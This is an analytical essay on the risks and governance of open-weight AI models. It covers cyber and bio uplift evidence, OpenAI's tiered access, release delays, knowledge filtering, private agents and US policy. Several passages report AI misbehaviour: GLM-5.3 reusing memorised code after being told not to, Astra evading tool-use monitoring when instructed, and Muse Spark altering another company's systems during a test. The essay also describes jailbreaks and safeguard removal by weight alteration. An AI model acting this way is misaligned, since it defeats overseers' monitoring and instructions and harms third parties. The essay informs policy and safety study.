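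Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. The difference is too small to show that either model is better. In another experiment, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack. It took eight hours, cost $20.40 and needed 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. Because the researcher was an expert, the result is better evidence of how much time a skilled attacker could save than of what a beginner could do.

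Altering the model's weights cut its refusal rate from over 90 percent to about 2 or 3 percent on two of Anthropic's three sets of harmful requests, with little loss of general scientific ability. Several developers published their own altered versions within days of the release, so attackers didn't need to make one.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only hosted models, so it has an interest in these results. However, CAISI broadly agreed about GLM-5.3's hacking ability and put it about four months behind the best American models. Developers offered some of those models only to vetted customers, while anyone could download GLM-5.3.

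The AI security company Irregular found a larger gap on long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of its 13 simulated attacks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that, in separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after Irregular's researchers had told it not to. A high score can therefore overstate how well a model would do with code it has never seen.

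That doesn't explain the whole result, because Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and turn them into a working attack. They reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers, which is how the same ability protects users.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

An AI agent can do much of the work of hacking itself, but in biology a person has to handle the cells and liquids, and a model's knowledge doesn't automatically make that person able to do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured how much of this knowledge novices could put into practice.

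The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus common in gene therapy, not a dangerous one. They told participants what to achieve but not how to do it.

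A randomly chosen group of 76 people could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The people who judged whether each task succeeded didn't know which group a participant was in.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group, which had no AI, (6.6 percent) completed the three central tasks. With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate relative to the internet group's runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times. The trial therefore rules out a tenfold increase under these conditions but not a doubling.

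Other results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further on average through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

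In the illustration with 100 attempts and a 0.1 percent success rate, multiplying the rate by 1.4 raises the chance of at least one success from about 10 to 13 percent. With multipliers at the low and high ends of the range, the chance would be 7 or 23 percent. The trial measured laboratory tasks, not attacks, so these figures show only how much the uncertainty matters.

As in the medical trial, the participants got less out of the models than the models' test scores would suggest. The models often made mistakes when a task needed exact technical specifications, and beginners couldn't easily spot these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. People with AI considered it less helpful by the end than in the second week, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

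The trial may still understate the danger. Someone with biological training might recognise the models' mistakes and gain more than a beginner, and a team could divide the work. More participants with AI than without it started each task, and an attacker who gets started has more chance to learn from failure. The trial also used older models. CAISI rates GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, making it stronger overall than the models in the trial.

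Developers treat newer models as more dangerous. Anthropic's safeguards, for example, divert many biology questions away from Fable. This caution doesn't measure uplift, because a company might block questions whose answers would have helped nobody. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in more detail, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct. Wrong answers could waste an attacker's time, as they seem to have done for some people in the trial.

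### Patches, bodies and materials

The two fields differ most in how people can defend themselves. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its maker can fix it and send the fix to every user. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to give Mythos Preview to selected defenders, found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.ai claims its GLM models have found over 2,400, according to Axios. If the makers fix these flaws before attackers find them, users are safer than they were before the models existed.

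A security patch protects only the machines that install it. Suppose a company releases a patch for a flaw in a million machines, and each month half of the remaining machines install it. After four months, 62,500 machines are still exposed, and after seven months about 7,800 are. If an open model could first find the flaw after seven months instead of four, about 55,000 fewer machines would be exposed at that point. The delay wouldn't help a hospital scanner or home router that never gets the patch.

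Attackers can also break into systems without finding software flaws. The espionage group in Anthropic's report relied heavily on tricking people into giving it access, and fixing software doesn't stop people from trusting a familiar-looking message. AI could help people recognise deceptive messages, but it also makes them easier to write.

Human bodies can't be patched remotely the way software can. During the Covid-19 pandemic, no country authorised a fully tested vaccine until almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world waited longer for doses. A new virus could spread widely in that time.

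But biology is harder for attackers too. The trial gave its 153 participants a working laboratory and the right materials, but only nine completed the central tasks. A real attacker would also have to obtain the equipment and materials, often from suppliers who could ask questions or refuse. Each attempt can take weeks, whereas a hacking agent can try many times in a night for a few dollars.

Software attacks are therefore likely to be frequent but usually repairable, while biological attacks are likely to be rare but could do irreversible damage. This division is rough, since an attack on a hospital or power grid can kill people. But society might be able to tolerate a larger increase in uplift in hacking than in biology.

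### Vulnerability and resilience

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that technology may eventually make mass destruction so easy that society as now organised could not survive. He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one could be a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from everyday materials, given that police can't watch everyone, governments don't reliably cooperate, and a few among billions of people would want to use one.

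If one success is enough for catastrophe, keeping the annual risk fairly low isn't enough, because the risk accumulates over time. In the earlier calculation, with 100 attempts a year and a success rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent in the first year but 63 percent over ten years.

Bostrom thought that surviving such an invention might take much stronger policing and world government, possibly with constant surveillance of everyone. He recognised that this could lead to tyranny. Such surveillance would also defeat much of the purpose of individual empowerment, because a state that could detect every secret laboratory could also detect a dissident planning a protest.

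In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the marginal-risk framework, argued for resilience. They think limits on who can have powerful AI will be hard to enforce as building it gets cheaper, and will concentrate power while they last. A society that relies on such limits may also be unprepared when one model leaks. They would put most defences where attacks arrive. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person, a hosted model or an open model wrote it.

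Elizabeth Seger, who separated the four meanings of democratisation, says the clearest argument for open models is preventing concentrated power. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports this in its summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Her argument and Bostrom's could both be right, in which case wide access lowers one risk of catastrophe and raises another.

The case for resilience is strongest in software, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Resilience can also help in biology, since cleaner indoor air and stocks of good masks would reduce the spread of both natural and engineered viruses. But these measures take years to put in place, while AISI's tests suggest that hacking abilities can reach open models within months. If abilities in biology spread as quickly, the defences might come too late even if society could afford them.

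People also disagree about how much evidence should justify a restriction. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that the law should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Regulators would weigh proven risks against benefits. That standard works well for frequent harms such as fraud, where losses soon show up in police and bank records.

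Judging the risk by past attacks works badly for rare catastrophes. If the chance of a successful biological attack were 5 percent a year, there would still be a 77 percent chance of five years without one. Regulators could therefore learn little from such a period, and might not have proof of the risk until the first disaster. Repeating the laboratory trial with newer models, more participants and some trained biologists would give them better evidence without waiting for an attack.

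## Can dangerous uses be limited without limiting everyone?

A developer has options between giving a dangerous ability to everyone and giving it to no one. It can offer the ability only to people it has checked, give defenders early access, or try to leave the ability out of the weights it publishes. Governments and companies can also make attacks harder to carry out, whichever model the attacker uses. Developers have tried several of these methods since 2025, so there is some evidence of how well they work and how much they hinder people who mean no harm.

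### Verified access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability "Critical" because the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating.

AISI's tests suggest that some models can carry out serious cyberattacks. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in all 11 runs it finished. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A setup error started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, so the test doesn't show that they could have broken in from outside.

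OpenAI released Astra to the public in September with safeguards that make it refuse advanced hacking requests. Ordinary users can still ask it to review code for weaknesses and write fixes. People who want more help have to apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work, which has two levels called Blue and Red.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a very large difference between the levels in how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The standard and Blue figures are for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Red figure is for a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

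| Level | Who can apply | Advanced requests completed | Safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | 1.5% | Standard |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | 2.0% | Standard |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses only | 95.0% | Reduced |

The 2 percent figure understates Blue's usefulness, because the test covered only the most advanced requests. Blue removes filters that also block routine defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. But it usually won't help an independent researcher who needs to prove that a flaw is dangerous.

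Individuals' access to Daybreak has narrowed. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* described an expansion in April to thousands of verified individuals, and in August OpenAI offered both Blue and Red to approved individuals. By the end of November, individuals could apply only for Blue, according to OpenAI's help page, although a few had Red as an exception. In September, OpenAI said Blue users would get GPT-6 Astra's advanced abilities after an initial group of testers, but in November Blue reduced the model's refusals only for people in an organisation that already had Red.

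Fortune (2026) reported that the initial testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI judges applicants partly on their identity, their intended use and their ability to strengthen the wider "cybersecurity ecosystem", and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. These criteria keep out a rich criminal better than a high price would, but the ecosystem criterion probably favours a well-known security company over an unknown volunteer, even if millions of people use the volunteer's software.

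Small organisations can seek access another way. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes a programme of credits, access and training for organisations that can't afford Daybreak, including local governments, charities and the maintainers of open-source software. OpenAI's form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, warns that applying guarantees neither money nor access to a model, so a maintainer with an urgent flaw to investigate can't count on the programme.

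Individuals also get worse terms than companies. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI told people with personal accounts in October that it would train its models on their Blue sessions from 29 November, even if they had opted out of training. These sessions can contain a client's code or unfixed flaws. After users protested, OpenAI said they could keep opting out, but it still went ahead with ending individuals' API access to Blue on 20 November. Neither change applied to business customers.

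OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's safety checks sometimes slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with security. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

The safeguards make misuse harder. OpenAI tested Astra with hacking requests written as "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would still have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers should succeed less often, because OpenAI also runs separate filters and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), makes the model more cautious with users it has flagged as risky.

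Identity checks can confirm who an applicant is, but they cannot predict what the applicant will do later, and a criminal can steal an approved person's account. OpenAI now requires individuals in Daybreak to use hardware security keys, which make such theft much harder.

Attackers can also avoid the checks by downloading an open model. Some researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who do this, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported in July that restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic were also driving security researchers to open models. Verified access therefore holds attackers back only while the restricted model can do things that open models can't.

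### Do defenders get enough time?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that society can't keep a dangerous AI ability scarce forever, so it should use what she calls the "adaptation buffer" to prepare. This buffer is the time between when people can see the ability coming and when it is widely available.

She compares AI with an imaginary world in which bombs need less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually the traces of uranium in ordinary soil would be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land. AI is like this because the cost of reproducing any given ability keeps falling. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that real nuclear controls have taken decades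 of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that governments could enforce them to some extent only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

Toner supports short delays. She also wants developers to measure dangerous abilities early, because an earlier warning gives people as much extra time to prepare as a delayed release does.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights until 28 August because the model's hacking skills had grown faster than the company expected. Before publishing the weights, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Paying customers could use the hosted version throughout, so the delay had very little effect on most people.

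Two weeks is a very short time to repair so many flaws. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and that only 53 of those flaws were public when it announced GLM-5.3, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The others stayed secret while Z.ai notified the projects. Each project had about nine flaws to fix on average, and some of that work fell to volunteers in their spare time. Maintainers may have repaired some flaws before the weights came out, but anyone who downloaded the model could start looking for the rest.

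In the earlier patching example, a flaw affected a million machines, and each month owners patched half of the machines still exposed. Suppose the maker first needs a month to write the fix, and attackers find the flaw when the head start ends. The table shows how many machines would still be exposed after head starts of different lengths.

| Head start | Time left to install the fix | Machines still exposed |
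|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | None | 1,000,000 |
| Two months | One month | 500,000 |
| Four months | Three months | 125,000 |
| Seven months | Six months | about 15,600 |

In this example, Z.ai's delay would have protected nobody on its own, but it added to the existing gap between closed and open models. Selected defenders had been using Claude Mythos Preview since April, more than four months before they faced attackers with GLM-5.3. Extending a four-month head start by two weeks reduces the number of exposed machines from 125,000 to about 88,000. That is a substantial benefit for a short wait, provided that someone has already found and reported the flaw.

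Z.ai also used the two weeks to strengthen the model's own safeguards, but these are less useful because users can remove them. Axios reported that the company acknowledged it couldn't control what people did with the weights after release. According to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence requires a security review only for companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to outside customers. That requirement wouldn't cover most criminals.

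In an essay for Meta, Zuckerberg describes a plan to give the government unfinished versions of new models, which would create a head start without delaying ordinary users. He doesn't say how early the government would get them. If it got a copy as good as the finished model two months before the public release, half of the machines in the example would still be exposed when everyone else got the model.

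The unfinished copy a government receives may be much less capable than the final model, though. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 more training on practical tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that this raised the model's ExploitBench score from 24.4 to 54.4 percent on Z.ai's own tests. A government with a copy from before this training would have missed many of the flaws that the finished model could exploit. It would also have to report the flaws it did find to the companies and volunteers who maintain the software, and its spies might prefer to keep some of them secret.

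Toner worries that even a long head start could fail if a new technique suddenly made already-downloaded models much better at hacking, or if several dangerous abilities arrived at once. Defending against biological threats takes even longer. The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine took almost eleven months, so the four-to-seven-month gap between open and closed models in hacking wouldn't be enough time to develop a vaccine in the usual way.

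### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of open models

If defenders can't prepare in time, a developer could try to publish a model trained without the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models did much worse on these subjects but as well as unfiltered models on unrelated ones.

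The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with earlier kinds of safeguards. This is probably the best evidence that a developer can build lasting protection into open weights. Someone has to supply the knowledge that a filtered model lacks, whereas a model trained to refuse still has it.

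But a filtered model could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt. An agent that can search the web might find some of what its developer removed. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing material from the rest of biology. Most people would lose almost nothing from filtering, since they never ask about these subjects. A scientist who studies dangerous viruses would get less help, and might need verified access to a hosted model instead.

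Chinese developers have since tried something similar with hacking. Moonshot said it had removed cyberattack-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping the model's general programming skills, according to Mehr News' *قابلیتهای سایبری هوش مصنوعی چینی محدود شد*, which cites Reuters. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent reduced hacking abilities in its Hy4 model. Alibaba went further and didn't release the weights of its latest Qwen model, which protects against misuse of the weights but also keeps people from using them for anything else.

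Hacking is likely to be harder to filter out than weapons biology. Most programmers never need to know how to make a biological virus more dangerous, but all of them need to find mistakes in code, which is also how an attack begins. A model can also improve at hacking through practice, without reading about it. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended. The companies' statements show that they tried to limit this ability, but not that a determined attacker couldn't restore it.

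Filtering knowledge of attacks out of a model makes it safer to publish but also less useful to defenders. When hosted models refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face, the company needed an open model that understood attack commands.

### Testing the worst case before release

People can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so testing it with the safeguards in place understates what attackers could do with it. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained versions of the gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology and hacking before the company released the models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

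Even these versions did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. They may have been slightly better at biology than other open models, but they weren't a large advance. These results were one reason OpenAI went ahead with the release. Ordinary users lost nothing, and the testing gave outsiders better grounds for trusting the decision than a list of refused questions would have.

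The test can still miss dangers, because OpenAI's researchers could only measure the abilities they managed to draw out of the model in 2025. If someone later finds a better way to train or equip the model, the developer can't withdraw the copies already released. Comparing the model only with those already available can also hide a danger that builds up over several releases.

DeepSeek may now withhold the weights of any of its models that is at or beyond the frontier in a risk area, such as cybercrime or biological weapons, unless the company's analysis documents a margin of safety, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The policy would leave most models open and restrict only the few that add a new danger, which is close to what a supporter of wide access should want. But DeepSeek documents the margin internally and decides whether it is wide enough.

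Testing of any kind is still unusual among Chinese developers. Actualno cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that only 3.6 percent (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies had published safety results. Many of the others were probably too weak to be dangerous, but without published results outsiders have to guess which ones.

### Defences that work against any model

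*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about limiting AI's spread, and adds that such limits block good uses as well as bad ones. It recommends supplementing them with measures that reduce the harm widely available abilities cause. Most of these measures are familiar, and they burden ordinary people mainly through taxes and higher prices rather than through refused questions.

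Physical materials are the clearest case. Zuckerberg expects governments to find it easier to control the production and distribution of harmful materials than the spread of knowledge. Toner suggests stronger screening by companies that make DNA to order, which can check both the order and the customer's identity. A hospital laboratory might wait a little longer for its order, but a hobbyist without an employer might have trouble proving that a project was legitimate.

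Screening depends on nearly every supplier taking part. Even if 95 percent of suppliers check their customers, an attacker can look for one that doesn't, so voluntary screening is much weaker than its coverage suggests. But screening works equally well against someone using a hosted model, someone using an open one, and a trained biologist who needs neither.

An AI company can find and fix software flaws itself. OpenAI used *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised model from November, to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers and Android phones. The Vanguard USA cites TechCrunch's report that the company spent $1.2 million and prepared patches for 948 potential flaws, or about $1,270 each. Everyone who installs the patches benefits, including people who have never used AI. Only selected Red customers can use GPT‑6 Cyber, so, as in Seger and colleagues'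 example of a drug-discovery laboratory, the public benefits from a dangerous tool without having access to it.

OpenAI still controls the money and chooses the projects, however. OpenAI may never get to a small, little-known program, even if a hospital depends on it. Z.ai's offer to scan open-source projects has the advantage that maintainers can request a scan, though they then have to fix whatever it finds.

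Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a general programme of such measures, which he called "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" means acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. He wants society to speed up the development of technologies that make people easier to protect than to attack. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of new viruses, and software that can be mathematically proven secure.

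Buterin's programme fits the goal of individual empowerment better than most safety proposals, because he prefers defences that don't give a central authority more power. A good air filter, for instance, protects everyone in a classroom without identifying anyone. A camera in every laboratory might also prevent an attack, but whoever watched the cameras could use them for other purposes.

Defences like these are hard to fund and to finish in time. Someone who buys an air filter for a shop protects every customer but bears the whole cost, so people will buy too few unless governments help. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin recognised that defences might not be ready when dangerous AI arrives, and suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. That would limit nearly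 everyone, which is a reason to start building defences early.

### Can an agent be private if someone has to look for misuse?

Zuckerberg promises a private mode that even Meta can't see into, but he also says AI companies should help the police identify people who misuse their systems. Meta could help the police with other conversations, but it would have almost nothing to show them from private mode. He doesn't explain how he would resolve this conflict.

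CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could discover people using Claude in ways that might support biological weapons partly because it ran the model and could see how it was used. Anthropic banned the accounts and reported them. But a dissident has good reason to fear this visibility into use, since a government could demand the same kind of records about a protest.

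WhatsApp, which Zuckerberg gives as his model, is an imperfect comparison. Meta can't read an encrypted message, but its recipient can report it. No one else receives a person's private conversation with an agent, so nobody can complain until the agent does something in the outside world.

Providers also watch for mistakes by the AI itself. OpenAI monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, such as running programs or browsing, and its system can stop an agent that seems to exceed its authority. If OpenAI switched off the monitoring for privacy, users would lose some protection from their own agents. However, OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the monitoring when researchers instructed it to try.

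A provider could ease the conflict by having a program check for misuse in conversations that no person can see. It could run the agent inside a sealed part of a processor, as Maple does, and run a misuse filter beside it. The filter could block a dangerous answer without sending the conversation to anyone. Outside experts could inspect the filter's code, and the hardware could confirm that the provider was running the version they inspected.

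A filter's effects depend heavily on what the company does after it flags a conversation. Suppose 100 million people use private agents and 100 of them are planning a serious attack. A filter that flags 99 percent of the attackers and, by mistake, 0.1 percent of everyone else will flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. If staff read every flagged conversation, roughly a thousand innocent people lose their privacy for each attacker found. If the filter only blocks the answer, nobody loses privacy, but the attackers stay anonymous and can try again with different words.

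A filter that checks one conversation at a time would also miss an attacker who spreads a project over several. For this reason, OpenAI has been making its safeguards better at connecting a user's conversations. A sealed system could keep an encrypted record of earlier warnings and become stricter as they add up, again without showing the warnings to staff. But a person could open a new account and start with a clean record unless the provider checked identities, and a dissident might not want to reveal theirs.

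OpenAI may already have something similar. Its help page says organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber without letting OpenAI keep their data must first set up "Private Safety Processing". The page doesn't explain how this works, so customers can't tell from it how private the processing is. But the requirement shows that OpenAI treats checking for misuse as compatible with keeping no data, at least for organisations it has approved.

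Another option is to make the most private service slightly less capable. Anyone with enough hardware can already run a strong open model without being watched. If Meta's private mode used a model no stronger than the best open one, it would give attackers little they couldn't already get, apart from saving them the cost of the hardware. Requests that needed a newer model's hacking or biology skills would go to a monitored service if the user agreed. With open models about four months behind, most people would hardly notice the difference.

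The dissident planning a protest would lose very little under this arrangement, because she doesn't need a model that can break into a hardened network. An independent security researcher would lose more, because she may need the strongest model to investigate an unrepaired flaw, and using it would reveal the flaw to its provider.

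## How do governments treat open-weight models?

Governments have mostly left people free to run open-weight models in private. As of 4 December 2026, neither US federal law nor the European Union's AI Act prohibited individuals from downloading and running one. The US government has considered restrictions mainly because the strongest open models are Chinese, but it has proposed more rules than it has adopted.

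| Measure | Status on 4 December 2026 | Whose access it affects |
|---|---|---|
| White House review of advanced models, with open models exempt | Voluntary and unpublished | The exemption protects developers' freedom to publish, and so individuals' access |
| US order against DeepSeek | In force, public since October | Limits federal civilian agencies |
| House committees' recommendations on Chinese models | Report of 20 November, not enacted | Would limit agencies, contractors and critical infrastructure |
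| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion | Would put pressure on companies and inform their customers |
| Bill to promote American open models | Advancing in Congress in September | Would mainly help firms, and individuals indirectly |
| EU AI Act | Law | Puts duties on developers, not on people who run models at home |
| Chinese export controls on models | Under consideration | Could deny future models to everyone abroad |
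| Antitrust protection in return for open releases | Think-tank proposal | Would protect large developers and give everyone more models |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | State law since 2025 | Protects people and firms that have their own hardware |

### The White House review

In early August, following an executive order of 2 June, the White House was finishing a framework for checking the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would not apply to open-weight models.

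The administration hadn't published the framework by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) lists what this leaves unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The exemption is therefore known only from press reports, and the administration could drop it without announcing a change.

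The exemption benefits individuals because developers can publish models without waiting for officials. But it is hard to defend on safety grounds because a developer can't recall an open release that turns out to be dangerous.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model. During a security test, a testing company's error gave the model access to the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt the newer model from testing.

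Some people think such tests are pointless because users can remove an open model's safeguards afterwards. Reviewers could address this by also testing what the model does without its safeguards, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. MacCarthy instead replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation. That isn't very convincing, since the provider of a closed model can refuse to fine-tune it and can close suspicious accounts.

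### The July letter and Anthropic's refusal to sign

The exemption came after two weeks of intense lobbying. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had alarmed American companies by approaching the performance of their best models at a fraction of the cost. The administration was considering a response, possibly including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

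On 22 July, more than 200 startups wrote to the government to oppose an outright ban, as The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reported. Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia, Meta, IBM and others also signed, appeared two days later.

The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from depending on one provider. They accept that nobody can recall published weights, but they think relying on a few closed models is risky too, because those models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

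Most of the benefits the letter's signatories describe go to startups, businesses, universities and public institutions. Individuals could still download the same models, but the signatories request nothing specifically for them. Many signatories would also profit. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and DoorDash uses Chinese open models in its own operations.

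Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and the list grew to more than 200 names. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined.

Nvidia and Meta both want more than for open models to stay legal. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the world needs both closed and open frontier models. That would require much stronger open releases than most American companies now make. In his August essay, Zuckerberg argued that American developers are at a disadvantage against Chinese rivals, including in training data, and that policy should reduce these disadvantages (Fortune, 2026). Easier access to data would help Meta whether or not it released the resulting models openly.

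Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. A ban on published models wouldn't help, because such a government could keep its most dangerous model secret.

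Amodei also worries that people will use open models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. But he thinks banning American businesses from using these models would not help prevent such attacks, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He would rather keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

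He agrees with much of the letter, including its claims about competition and customers' control. He rejects the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where an attacker might move quickly and a defence could take years. He thinks tests before release should settle such questions.

Compulsory tests could still lead to something close to a ban on the strongest open models. Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails, but the tests would do little good if its developer could publish it anyway. If most of the strongest open models failed because users can remove their safeguards, people would be left with weaker ones. Anthropic sells only hosted models and would gain from this, although Amodei writes that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal. People who run small models on laptops probably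 wouldn't be affected, since he would test only highly capable models.

### Chinese models in American products

Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. By April, models from Chinese laboratories accounted for more than 45 percent of weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many models.

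The US government has restricted its own agencies but not the public. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported that an order that became public in October banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. On 20 November, the chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released the results of a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models (House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026)).

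The inquiry examined three companies. Airbnb uses an Alibaba model for customer support, DoorDash has deployed several Chinese models, and Anysphere built the model behind its Cursor coding tool on one from Moonshot. The committees found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. They also found that no American open model matches them on both price and performance.

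In the report's foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee compare these models with Huawei's network equipment. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees think AI models will be harder to remove because companies can rename them and build them into other products.

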